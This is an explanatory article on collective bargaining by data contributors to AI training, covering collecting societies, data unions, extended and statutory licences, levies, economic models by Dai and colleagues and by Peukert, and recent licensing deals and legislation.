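# Would collective bargaining by data contributors slow or redirect frontier AI?

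## Who contributes data and how they could bargain together

Collective bargaining by data contributors is joint negotiation between the companies that build AI models and the people and firms whose work or activity becomes training data. These contributors include novelists, record labels, newspapers, programmers who post code, people who chat with an assistant, and doctors paid by the hour to grade a model's answers. Most have little bargaining power alone, because one novel or forum thread makes almost no difference to a model trained on trillions of words, and the developer can do without it. A hundred thousand authors acting through one representative are harder to do without, and together they might win payment or conditions that none of them could win alone.

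People disagree about how collective bargaining by data contributors would affect frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress, asked the public about AI and copyright in 2023 and received more than 10,000 comments. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the Office's report, describes some people's warnings that a duty to license would throttle the technology because nobody can clear rights at that volume. Others fear that unlicensed training turns artists' own work into competition against them. There is little direct experience to draw on, since collective licences for AI training are recent and, within the EU, still rare, according to a 2025 EU Council questionnaire quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. Most claims about the effects are therefore forecasts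 based on cost figures, economic models and the record of older industries such as music.

### Where human work enters a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training compares the model's output with an example and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Developers repeat this in stages, using different data in each.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, usually teaches a model to predict the next word across an enormous corpus of text. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that this stage often takes orders of magnitude more data and computing power than later training and produces many of a model's sophisticated abilities. Much of the text comes from the open web. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, told the Office that it contributed 82% of the raw tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

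Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), published in July for its model Claude Opus 5, gives a more recent inventory. The corpus holds more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. Its sources include Common Crawl, the code site GitHub, commercially licensed datasets, private datasets from other suppliers, Anthropic's own web crawler, physical texts the company acquired, and chats from users who allow it. Some of the data is synthetic, generated by other AI models, and has no author to bargain with. The contributors at this stage are nearly everyone who has published anything, plus a few who signed a contract. The summary gives broad size ranges but not each source's share, so an outsider cannot work out how much of the corpus is licensed.

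Post-training then turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. It needs far less data, and people create much of it deliberately. For Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model, Anthropic engaged crowd workers through data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model to find weaknesses. Users also contribute when they press a feedback button.

Developers also commission work from professionals. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that a computer can check whether a program runs, but no comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay people in those trades to write one. The feature follows Katya, a content marketer who had lost her work to ChatGPT and joined several hundred others on a project at Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. They wrote questions that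 a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal, spending several hours on each task. Nobody told Katya whose model the work was for, and the project ended within days of her arrival.

Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. According to a financial document reported by the news site The Information and summarised in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*, the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, and it pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Unlike novelists, these experts have no back catalogue to bargain with. Their leverage is that a developer cannot scrape work they have not done yet, but having very few buyers weakens it.

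The remaining point of entry for data comes after training. Many assistants search the web or an archive while they answer, and the software passes the pages it finds to the model along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it draws on the same newspapers, journals and forums as training, and a single contract can cover both uses. For example, three British licensing bodies have announced an opt-in licence that covers training, further training for narrower tasks, and retrieval, according to Mondaq's *UK's Collective Licensing Initiative Aims to Harmonize AI and Copyright Law*. Publishers can withhold new articles, which assistants need to answer questions about current events. But as of early 2026, publishers could not opt out of Google's AI-written search summaries without also leaving Google search, according to *A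 Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026).

The people who produce data are often not the ones who sign the licensing deals. Reddit, for example, licenses its users' posts to Google for about $60 million a year. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists 24 major deals and finds that only 7 pay the original creators. The true number may be a little higher, because the paper marks several of the other 17 as unclear, partial or not applicable. It also highlights the French newspaper Le Monde, where journalists used union leverage to win 25% of the AI licensing revenue.

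### How the institutions work

A collecting society, also called a collective management organisation, licenses the works of many rightsholders at once. Each member signs a mandate, a contract that authorises the society to license certain uses. The society then sells users a blanket licence, which covers its members' combined works, called the repertoire, for a single fee that the society and the user negotiate. It monitors use, collects the money and distributes it under set rules. Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026) gives the example of a radio station that plays hundreds of songs a day, each with its own composers, lyricists, publishers and labels. The Center is itself such a society and has an interest in the model, but its point that collective licensing reduces transaction costs is sound. The licence covers only members'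 works, so an author can refuse by not joining.

That last feature is a serious gap for AI training, because developers want nearly everything. Wolters Kluwer observes that small and independent creators are the least likely to know about a society or find time to join. Some laws close part of the gap with mandatory collective management, under which authors can exercise a right only through a society, though the society may still refuse a developer's request.

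A data union bargains for its members over their data, including data that is often outside copyright, such as chat logs, ratings and browsing records. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) sets out the fullest version of the idea. Members pool their information, or the right to control it, and authorize a representative they trust to negotiate with AI companies. Members share in the gains, and only they are party to the negotiation that sets the price.

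Many platforms already hold their users' data under terms of service, and some now rewrite those terms to force consent to training, so a union may have nothing left to withhold. Competition law is another obstacle, since sellers who agree on a price can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to declare a safe harbour for contributors who bargain together. Collecting societies face the same risk, and the two large American music societies, ASCAP and BMI, have long operated under antitrust decrees. US law exempts employees' unions from most antitrust liability, but independent contractors, who do much of the expert data work, generally lack that protection.

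An extended collective licence also covers rightsholders who never joined the collecting society that negotiated it. Sweden developed the arrangement in the early 1960s because a growing number of rightsholders belonged to no society, which Queen Mary University of London's *Extended Collective Licensing for AI Training* (2024) calls the "outsider problem". The society must first show that it represents a substantial number of the owners in some class of works. Once the state authorises it, the society negotiates a fee with users, and the law extends the contract to all other owners in the class, who can opt out.

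Opting out works less well for AI than for broadcasting. Spain published a draft scheme for generative AI in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after authors' organisations protested. The draft gave developers ten working days to stop using a work once its owner had opted out. Wolters Kluwer notes that it did not explain how developers could do this for a model already on the market. Removing one work's influence from trained weights is very hard without retraining the model.

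A statutory licence, which American lawyers usually call a compulsory licence, lets anyone who meets conditions set by law use works in a defined way without the owner's permission. Users typically have to file notices and pay royalties at a rate set by statute or a public body. The parties don't have to negotiate, but the U.S. Copyright Office reports that rate proceedings are often contentious, can run for years and cost the participants large sums in legal fees. The Office has historically been wary of these licences and reserves them for cases where the market cannot work.

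A levy ties payment even less closely to particular works. The law imposes a charge on a category of business or product, and the money goes into a fund that pays creators by formula. Many European countries already add such a charge to the price of copying devices or blank media to compensate for private copying. An AI levy would usually be a percentage of AI revenue. The developer would owe it regardless of which works went into the model, so collecting it wouldn't require tracing them, but someone would still have to decide who gets the money.

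| Institution | Who sets the price | Can a contributor refuse? | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting society | Society and developer, by negotiation | Yes, by staying out | Members, and developers that sign |
| Data union | Union and developer, by negotiation | Yes, if the member still controls the data | Members, and developers that sign |
| Extended collective licence | Society and developer, by negotiation under state oversight | Yes, by opting out | Every rightsholder in the class who has not opted out, and developers that sign |
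| Statutory licence | Statute or a public body | No | Every rightsholder in scope, and developers that use the licence |
| Levy | Legislature or a public body | No | Every developer in the charged category |

The central trade-off is that coverage tends to widen from the top of the table to the bottom, while the power to refuse disappears. Negotiators get leverage from the threat to withhold data, which contributors cannot make under a statutory licence or a levy. They can still lobby the legislature or argue before the rate-setting body, but that is more politics and litigation than bargaining.

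### What there is to bargain over besides money

Contributors can ask for limits on use. A licence may allow training but not retrieval, run for a few years, or restrict how much of a text the model may reproduce word for word, as HarperCollins's book deal with Microsoft does. They can also ask for disclosure, because without it a society can hardly check that a developer has followed the licence. EU law already requires a public summary of training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum format for it. Compliance has been patchy. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that even the published summaries were very difficult to find.

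Data contributors could also bargain for limits on products. The best evidence that workers can win these comes from Hollywood and the press. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement bars studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recounts that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won consent and compensation rules for digital replicas, and that NewsGuild contracts cover human oversight of AI-assisted journalism. But *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that the writers' agreement leaves open whether studios may train models on writers' work. These unions were also bargaining with employers that use AI. A frontier developer that does not employ screenwriters has less reason to agree to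 their terms, and the wider terms Vincent and colleagues suggest, such as constraints on downstream applications, are so far only a proposal.

### Whether a developer needs a deal at all

How much contributors can get depends on what each side is left with if the talks fail (its outside option). For published works, that depends on whether developers can legally copy them without a licence, which is unsettled. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying case by case, and dozens of lawsuits have tested its limits. The EU has a text-and-data-mining exception, which lets companies copy works for computer analysis unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. In *Licensing works for AI*, Still (2026) describes the exception's scope as uncertain for generative models and asks whether Nordic collecting societies comply with EU law when they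 extend licences to uses that an exception already allows.

If the law permits training without a licence, developers don't need to buy one from a collecting society for books already in circulation. Paywalled archives, future works and expert labour keep their value either way, because developers need access to the material or people's effort as well as permission.

### Slowing, concentration and redirection

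People tend to conflate three effects that bargaining could have on frontier AI, though these can occur separately. Slowing means a given capability arrives later than it would without bargaining. Concentration means fewer developers at the frontier. Redirection means developers change what they train models on or build them for.

A flat licence fee of, say, several hundred million dollars might concentrate AI development without slowing it, because the richest developers might pay and carry on at the same pace while a start-up gave up. A small levy on revenue might move money to creators without slowing or concentrating development. If musicians refused to license at any price and the courts backed them, developers might drop music generators and work on coding tools instead, which would redirect development without delaying general capability and might even advance it slightly. Scarce data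 could also slow development without concentrating it, if it held back every developer equally.

Slowing is the hardest of the three to observe, because it means estimating how fast AI would have advanced without the bargaining. Counting developers at the frontier is fairly simple once people agree where the frontier lies, and training summaries and product launches give at least a rough view of redirection.

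## The case that bargaining would spread power and keep AI supplied with good data

The strongest supporters of collective bargaining by data contributors expect it to spread power more widely and deny that it would slow AI down. Their case starts from an old problem in the economics of information. A newspaper investigation may cost $100,000 to produce, while a copy costs almost nothing, and competition pushes the price of any good towards the cost of making one more unit. If anyone could copy and resell the investigation, its price would fall to about zero and the newspaper would never recover the cost of producing it.

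Societies have eased this problem through copyright and patents, secrecy, public funding of research, and private monopoly, according to a 2025 position paper by Vincent and colleagues for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It also helped that finding the useful part of a long technical report took time and skill, so people paid for the report or for an expert who had read it.

AI removes much of that difficulty. A model can easily restate the facts and ideas in a text, which copyright doesn't protect. When everyone can do this, the gains from public knowledge go to whoever can act on it at scale, which mostly means whoever has the most capital. A small laboratory and a large drug company may both learn of a promising molecule, but only the drug company can pay for clinical trials. Large firms also have a stronger motive to fund research for their own use and keep it secret. Vincent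 and colleagues expect capital to become more concentrated as a result, and they call the extreme case a "capital singularity".

That last step is a conjecture. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that it has been an open question whether large pools of capital earn better returns than small ones. They reason that AI will give large pools the better returns, but offer no measurements.

Vincent and colleagues propose data unions, in which contributors would hold information jointly and release it on agreed terms. At present, they argue, information is either private to one owner or open to everyone, and openness most helps those best equipped to exploit it. With unions, the price of information would rise above zero, the money would pay for new work, and many organisations would hold some market power. They admit in a footnote that organised contributors could become a "labor cartel", which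 would also be bad for markets, but they don't say at what point that would happen.

### Friction now, better data later

Vincent and colleagues write that bargaining by data contributors will enhance the progress of information technology rather than impede it. They also say in their abstract that bargaining will create "market frictions". Both claims can be true only if better data speeds progress more than the frictions slow it.

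Bargaining would slow developers at first, because they would pay more and wait for negotiations to finish. Later it would help them, because people who earn something from their work keep producing it, so models don't run short of fresh material. People with a stake in the result also supply better data, whereas people who feel exploited hide what they know or stop contributing in good faith. The claim that bargaining helps progress therefore depends on how much frontier models still need new human work, and on whether the payments reach people who would otherwise stop producing it.

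Vincent has since been more open, in the Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit*, about extra data costs "that slow down AI progress in the short term", which publicly funded datasets could partly offset. He thinks many developers would gain anyway, because rules that protect novelists from copying would also protect developers from rivals who train on their models' outputs. In his hypothetical example, a laboratory is about to lose $5 billion in contracts to a cheaper copy of its model. It pays $3 billion for data under new rules that stop the copying, and ends up $2 billion ahead. The laboratory comes out ahead only if the copiers obey the rules, and Vincent warns that a system confined to the United States would push training into other jurisdictions.

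His co-author Matt Prewitt doubts that data contributors would have much leverage over frontier developers. In *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, Prewitt (2025) judges that specialised data is unlikely to be critical to the best general models, but he expects it to let cheaper models compete with the leaders in particular fields. In one of his thought experiments, a public hospital system pools a whole country's medical records and trains a leading medical model for its citizens' benefit. If he is right, joint control of data would do little to slow or speed up frontier developers. It would mainly redirect AI development, producing more good specialist models that the largest companies don't own.

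Prewitt's foundation, RadicalxChange, calls its version of the idea "sectoral data bargaining". Henderson and Lakoubay (2025), in *EU Data Union Strategy*, explain that union representatives would set prices and licensing terms for a whole sector, so that AI companies couldn't get round the agreement by buying from individuals. They argue that this would accelerate AI development, by analogy with the industrial revolution, when organising gave workers a counterweight to factory owners, but they don't estimate the effect.

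These proposals grew out of an older idea called "data as labor". In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Leonard Goff and colleagues argued that data should be treated as work that people earn from, rather than as a by-product of free services that companies may collect. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl developed the idea the same year in their book *Radical Markets*, which proposed unions that could bargain with the large platforms and organise strikes.

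A data strike is weaker than a factory strike in one way, because a developer can often replace the withheld data with something similar that somebody else has given away. The Data Leverage Newsletter gives the hypothetical example of a writers' collective that is still negotiating when a research group releases free textbooks on the same subjects. The price of the writers' work could fall to zero, even though nobody acted in bad faith. Vincent calls this "accidental scabbing". He doesn't want to ban open publishing, so his collectives would have to accept the risk.

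### A model with one dominant buyer

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models part of this argument as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others respond. A single AI firm offers each creator a price, and each creator then decides how much effort to put in.

The firm wants to know X, the best answer to a user's question. The work of creator i is an imperfect clue to it:

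sᵢ = X + εᵢ + βᵢη

Here εᵢ is the creator's own error. Its variance is 1/hᵢ, where hᵢ is the creator's effort, so careful work is more accurate. η is an error that creators share, such as a fashion or a common prejudice, and βᵢ measures how far creator i goes along with it, from near zero for an original creator to high for an imitator.

The firm combines the clues into an estimate of X and earns revenue equal to K, the precision of that estimate (one divided by its variance). Effort costs the creator ½chᵢ², where c is a constant. A creator offered a price pᵢ per unit of effort will supply hᵢ = pᵢ/c. To obtain effort hᵢ, the firm must therefore pay chᵢ² in total, which is twice what the effort costs the creator. This gives two different totals:

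Firm's profit = K − Σchᵢ²

Social welfare = K − Σ½chᵢ²

The firm buys too little because of that factor of two. To get more effort from a creator, it must raise the price on every unit, including those it could have had at the old price. A monopsonist, or dominant buyer, therefore does better by buying less at a lower price.

With two fully original creators and c = 1, K is h₁ + h₂. The firm maximises profit by offering each creator a price of ½, and each supplies half a unit of effort, so K is 1. Social welfare would be highest if each supplied a full unit, making K equal to 2. The firm won't pay for that, because doubling a creator's effort would quadruple the payment from ¼ to 1 while adding only ½ to revenue.

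Imitation can shrink the shortfall in effort. The market produces effort of (1 − βᵢΛ)²/2c, while the best level for society is (1 − βᵢΛ)²/c. Λ measures how much the shared error reduces the value of more work, and it is calculated from everyone's effort, separately for the market and for the best level. For a fully original creator, βᵢ is zero, so the market delivers exactly half the best level. In a large crowd of identical imitators, the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the square of effort, so the cube of effort halves and effort itself falls only to about 79% of the best level.

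Dai and colleagues call this gap the "originality penalty". In news coverage, for example, the first report of an event is very valuable and the tenth is nearly worthless, so the firm's low price does little harm by discouraging the tenth reporter. The original creator, whose every extra hour would have been useful, cuts back most. The penalty is measured against the social best and doesn't necessarily mean that the firm pays original creators a lower price per unit.

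A second version of the model runs over time, and creators use AI in their work. As the AI improves, imitators rely on it more and their shared error grows. Old data also loses value, so the firm has to keep buying. It offers everyone the same price because it can't tell original work from imitation when it buys. Once the imitators' data is almost worthless, the price can't rise above 1/(1 + R), where R is the number of imitators for each original creator at that price. With nine imitators per original creator, the limit is 0.1, although a unit of original effort may be worth as much as 1, so original creators with better options leave.

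The model then reaches a ceiling that more data can't lift:

K̄ = (−σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4λ/β²)) / 2λ

In this formula σ² is the basic variance of the shared error, β is how strongly imitators follow it, and λ is how fast the error grows as the model improves. An infinite number of imitators can average away their individual errors but not the error they share. If σ² and β are both 1, the ceiling on precision is 1 with no feedback from AI (λ close to 0) and ½ when λ is 2. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision".

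The single price matters because, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, a firm that could pay different types of contributors different prices could keep paying original creators well, and they would have no reason to leave. Developers already do something like this when they hire financial analysts and doctors to write and grade answers. The curse is therefore a more plausible worry for bulk purchases of web text than for the expert work used in post-training.

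### How an intermediary could fix the underpayment

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that represents all the creators at once. Raising the price per unit is not enough. In the two-creator case, a price of 1 would bring out the best effort, but the firm would pay out all 2 that it earned, leaving nothing for profit or the intermediary's costs.

The intermediary therefore uses a two-part tariff, which combines a price per unit with a fixed sum. Writing ĥᵢ for the socially best effort, the payments are:

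Creator i receives cĥᵢhᵢ + Bᵢ

The firm pays Σcĥᵢhᵢ + L

The price per unit brings out the right amount of effort. The fixed sums Bᵢ and L can be positive or negative, and they move money around without changing anyone's reason to work. The firm and the intermediary bargain over S, the surplus left after all costs and after everyone has received what they could have earned elsewhere. Creators together get a share α, which stands for their bargaining power, and divide it in proportions φᵢ:

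φᵢ ∝ ĥᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂hᵢ)(τĥ) dτ

This is an Aumann–Shapley-style rule. It credits each creator with what their extra effort would add to the surplus at each step if everyone's effort rose together from zero to the best level. Each creator's share reflects their total credit, so those whose work duplicates other people's get less.

In the two-creator case, suppose that bargaining power is equal, the intermediary costs nothing to run and nobody has an alternative source of income.

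| | Firm sets the price | Intermediary with a two-part tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per creator | ½ | 1 |
| Precision of the model | 1 | 2 |
| Firm's total payment for data | ½ | 1½ |
| Firm's profit | ½ | ½ |
| Each creator's gain after the cost of effort | ⅛ | ¼ |

The firm spends three times as much on data and gets a model twice as precise, and creators' gains double. This is the clearest support for the claim that bargaining could improve AI, though it is a theoretical result and not a measurement. The firm is no better off than before, so if the creators had slightly more bargaining power, it would prefer to go back to buying from individuals. The intermediary needs some way to prevent that, which is why Henderson and Lakoubay want sector-wide terms that developers can't bypass.

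The model does not support the claim that bargaining would reduce concentration, because it has one AI firm throughout. Real developers compete for data, which should already push prices up somewhat, so the true underpayment may be smaller than a half.

Dai and colleagues also assume an intermediary that knows how original each creator is, what effort costs and what everyone could earn elsewhere. A real intermediary would have to learn this from members who gain by exaggerating. Existing prices could guide it at first, because people already pay for books and music, but if training AI became the main market for new content, it would have no outside price to copy. RadicalxChange thinks rough estimates would be enough. Its *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) cites work by Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez, who would divide payments using the mixture of sources in the training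 data and the measured relationship between data and performance, both of which developers already track.

The intermediary in the model also acts only in creators' interests. Real collecting societies must pay staff and please large members, and their members argue over the formula for dividing the money. Dai and colleagues set these problems aside and leave open whether enough creators would join voluntarily.

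Dai and colleagues' model also makes unpaid training look worse than it is by assuming that creators produce nothing if the firm doesn't pay them. It leaves out readers, employers and reputation as reasons to work. Dai and colleagues cite real declines, including the fall in traffic to the programming site Stack Overflow after ChatGPT arrived and a field experiment in which Google's AI summaries diverted readers from publishers. In both cases, sites lost visitors because AI answered the visitors' questions. Payment for training would keep creators working only if it made up for the lost audience.

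### What contributors have tried

Most data deals so far have been private contracts between a developer and a company that holds a lot of content. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) analysed 73 public deals and found that most of the value went to aggregators and that documented royalties to creators rounded to zero. Many terms were secret, so some creators may have received money that the study didn't count. Still, the finding fits the view that individuals get little when nobody bargains for them.

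The best-documented attempt at a collective licence comes from Sweden. In September 2025 the music society Stim, which represents 100,000 artists, licensed Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets fans generate songs. Stim called the agreement the world's first of its kind with an AI music company, as Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews. Licensees must use independent technology to trace each output back to the works that influenced it, according to *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, an announcement from CISAC, the international federation of authors' societies. The preferred supplier is Sureel.

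Stim, the Swedish music rights society, gives its members a strong right to refuse AI training. According to *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music*, members first register their works with Sureel, which forbids training on them by default, and then opt in if they want to license them. Stim regards its deal with Songfox as a pilot and has since promised that no work will enter an AI licence unless its creator approves that particular work. This protects musicians, but it also means a developer can't buy the whole repertoire at once, which is the main attraction of a blanket licence. Stim reports growing demand from AI companies for licensed music, but it has an interest in saying so, and Songfox is a song-making start-up, not a frontier developer.

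The Copyright Licensing Agency, Publishers' Licensing Services and the authors' society ALCS intend their British opt-in licence for rightsholders who are too small to make their own deals. Large publishers can still sell to developers directly, so the licence may lack the catalogues that developers want most. Other Nordic societies could offer wider coverage than Stim through extended collective licences if EU law permits these for AI training, but Still questions whether it does.

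The RSL Collective, launched in September 2025, offers to negotiate and collect fees for web publishers, who attach machine-readable licence terms to their pages. At launch, Reddit and Yahoo supported it, but no major AI developer had agreed to pay.

Data unions have achieved even less. Prewitt concedes that there are few major successes and gives some reasons. The law doesn't clearly define such bodies, so organisers lack a template. Most have tried to protect existing data, but leverage comes from producing something unique. Many also act as brokers for each member's preferences, whereas a union must sometimes overrule a member to bargain for the group. RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* describes two trials in which the foundation took part: a legal framework for looking after a dataset of British choir recordings, and a tool to help news organisations control access to their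 archives. These demonstrations don't show that a frontier developer will pay.

People who label data have organised too, but they rarely bargain directly with AI developers. In May 2023, *Time* reported that more than 150 workers in Nairobi had voted to form a union. They had moderated or labelled content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT as employees of contractors. A contractor has limited room to raise pay when its client can move the work to another firm or country.

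Societies outside Europe complain that developers don't negotiate at all. APRA AMCOS, the music society for Australia and New Zealand, said in a submission to a parliamentary committee that "not one major AI platform" had asked for a licence to use copyright material in Australia in four years. The society is lobbying and can't see private talks with other rightsholders, but its complaint is what one would expect if developers train abroad and don't think they need Australian permission. Some legislators have sided with creators. In 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that British copyright law was failing to reward creators for AI's use of their work and that the government had a duty to act. The same year, an Australian Senate committee recommended that the government require developers to license and pay for copyrighted training material.

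In 2021 someone at Anthropic wrote an internal memo proposing to give data producers a share of the profits from the models they helped train. The memo later became public in a lawsuit. RadicalxChange reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the idea seriously, but that no AI company has built or publicly proposed such a scheme since. The foundation argues that no company can afford to pay while its competitors train on the same material for free. This reasoning supports rules that bind every developer, which a voluntary society can't impose.

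### The antitrust obstacle

American organisers worry about being treated as a cartel, even where a court might eventually side with them. Vincent and colleagues propose a safe harbour, to which RadicalxChange would add binding arbitration when talks between a qualifying group and a large AI developer fail. The precedent is the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which let farmers sell through cooperatives without breaking antitrust law. As in the model by Dai and colleagues, keeping sellers apart protects the buyer when the buyer has the market power.

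The idea has support from the White House, whose *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to consider letting rightsholders negotiate payment collectively without antitrust liability. The administration has been less receptive to AI companies that want their own exemption so they can slow development together. Law360 reported its response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

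The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in June, would let small music owners negotiate jointly with generative AI companies and jointly refuse to license to them. Songwriters and recording owners generally qualify if they earned less than $1 million from licensing in the previous year. The joint refusal matters most because it would legalise a strike. But one badly drafted condition limits the negotiations to music owners and large online music platforms. Read literally, it would exclude many of the AI companies the bill is supposed to cover, and it might also exclude a professional negotiator. Small musicians are also the contributors that a frontier developer could most easily do without.

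A similar bill for news publishers has passed the Senate Judiciary Committee more than once without reaching a vote of the full Senate.

Even a broad safe harbour would solve only part of the problem. The White House wants any such law not to address when or whether developers need a licence, and it believes that training on copyrighted works is legal without one. The Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defence in a copyright case in September 2026, according to *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026). If the courts agree that no licence is needed, contributors could lawfully refuse as a group to license their works, but developers could still lawfully copy them. Binding arbitration would give contributors more leverage if it applied to developers whether or not they wanted a licence. But an arbitrator who imposed a price on both sides would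 do much the same job as the public bodies that set rates for statutory licences.

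## The case for payment by law, without a right to refuse

Some economists and policymakers would go further than binding arbitration and replace bargaining with a statutory licence or a levy, which would leave owners no right to refuse. Supporters of data unions see that right as the source of contributors' leverage, but those who favour payment by law think it harms the public, because each work that an owner withholds or overprices makes AI a little worse or more expensive.

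*The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study requested by the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, makes this case most fully. Christian Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, separates the stock of existing works from the flow of new ones. Paying an author for a novel from 1995 adds nothing to what models can train on today, but the prospect of payment may decide whether the author writes another. He therefore argues that society should pay creators enough to keep new work coming and no more. He gives the most weight to users because they get most of the benefit. He cites an estimate that AI was worth about $97 billion a year to American users beyond what they paid, compared with industry revenue of $7 billion.

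### How the model works

Peukert measures the value of AI by A, the most that any user would pay for it. It depends on how much existing work developers can train on and how fresh that work is:

A = σᵞ · D · μᵐ

D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of it that developers may use. The exponent γ sets how sharply A falls when works are missing. Peukert puts γ at 2.88, so if a tenth of the works are missing, A falls by about 26%. The drop is this large because the missing works aren't a random sample. A few large owners, such as stock-photo sites, tend to withdraw a lot of similar material at once.

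Freshness, μ, compares the supply of new work with what has gone stale:

μ = N / λD, up to a maximum of 1

N is the number of new works each month, and λ is the share of the stock that loses its value in that month, which Peukert sets at 1.5%. When creators replace all the lost stock, μ is 1 and A keeps its full value. The exponent m sets how much a shortfall lowers A. Peukert sets m at 0.5, so a fall of a fifth in new work lowers A by about 11%.

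Demand follows a straight line, p = A − BQ, where p is the price, Q is the amount of use and B is how far the price must drop to attract more use. Developers pay creators a royalty, which is a fraction r of revenue, and the market settles at:

Q = κ(1 − r)/(1 − κr) · A/B

p = (1 − κ)/(1 − κr) · A

The parameter κ runs from 0 to 1 and measures competition. Near 1, developers compete so hard that the price falls almost to zero. At 0.5, with no royalty, they supply as much as a single monopolist with no running costs would choose. Suppose that κ is 0.5, A is 100 and B is 1:

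| Royalty rate | Price | Use | AI revenue | Royalties left after 10% for administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 2% | 50.5 | 49.5 | 2,500 | 45 |
| 30% | 58.8 | 41.2 | 2,422 | 654 |

A 2% royalty cuts use by about 1%, and a 30% royalty cuts it by about 18%. At 30%, users lose about 400 in value and developers lose about 800 in income.

The formula assumes this rise in price. If serving an extra user cost nothing, a percentage royalty would give a monopolist no reason to charge more, since the price that brings in the most revenue would also leave the most after the royalty. Running a model does cost money, so some rise is realistic, but its size can't be worked out from the formula, which leaves out running costs.

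The royalties go into a pool, and administrators keep a share τ:

Creators' pool = (1 − τ) · r · p · Q

Peukert sets τ at 10%, the average overhead at 19 European collecting societies and similar bodies. The best royalty for society is the smallest one whose pool covers the extra cost of raising creators' output from what they would produce unpaid to the level at which μ is 1. The data goes stale if the rate is lower, while a higher rate raises prices and overhead without improving the AI, because μ can't exceed 1.

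### The results, and what they depend on

Peukert took A and B from an experiment that offered Americans money to give up AI. He set κ at 0.988 so that revenue would be about $2.25 billion a year, his estimate for the United States. He also used a study of the photo site Unsplash, which found that contributors upload about 21% less once a site gives their work to AI developers. He then compared four policies and the royalty that creators would choose for themselves. The amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

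| Policy | Total | Users | Developers | Creators, after the cost of extra work | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the best royalty for society | 98.8 | 96.7 | 2.3 | about 0 | −0.2 |
| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | 84.6 | 54.9 | 1.3 | 32.2 | −3.8 |
| Free exception | 79.8 | 77.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Free exception with opt-out | 73.9 | 72.1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
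| Royalty that is best for creators | 63.6 | 25.0 | 0.6 | 43.0 | −5.0 |

The split between users and developers under the two exceptions, and the developers' figure in the bottom row, are calculations from Peukert's formulas.

The statutory licence does best because it gives developers all the existing works and pays for new ones. Users gain the most from it. Developers also do better than under the free exception, since fresher data makes their product more valuable. Creators break even by design. The royalty covers the cost of their extra work and leaves them about $3 million in total, compared with about $32 billion from bargaining, so their representatives understandably dislike the idea.

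Peukert's figures imply that the best royalty is about half of all AI revenue, though he calls it "modest". Creators receive $2.2 billion, administrators take $0.2 billion and developers keep $2.3 billion. In the model, this royalty roughly doubles the price of AI but reduces its use by only about 1%, because competition has already pushed the price far below what most users would pay. The rate is high because developers in the model earn so little revenue. The same $2.4 billion would be about 5% of a $50 billion market.

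In the result for the licensing market, creators keep $32.2 billion, spend $2.2 billion on new work and lose $3.8 billion to administration, so their royalties come to about 97% of AI revenue. The price rises more than twentyfold and use falls by about a quarter. Actual licensing looks nothing like this. Google's deal with Reddit, for example, costs Google a tiny fraction of its revenue. Peukert's written argument against licensing markets is that owners are hard to find and deals leave gaps in the data. But at a royalty this generous, nearly every owner would agree to license, so the statutory licence's $14 billion advantage over bargaining comes from the price and has little to do with gaps.

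The statutory licence's $19 billion advantage over a free exception depends on m, the importance of fresh work. Total welfare in the model rises with the square of A, so when m is 0.5, a 21% fall in new work reduces the value of AI to society by about 21%. If m were 0.05, the free exception would be worth about $99 billion, slightly more than the statutory licence. Peukert says that m is hard to measure and varies from news, which dates within hours, to literature, which hardly dates.

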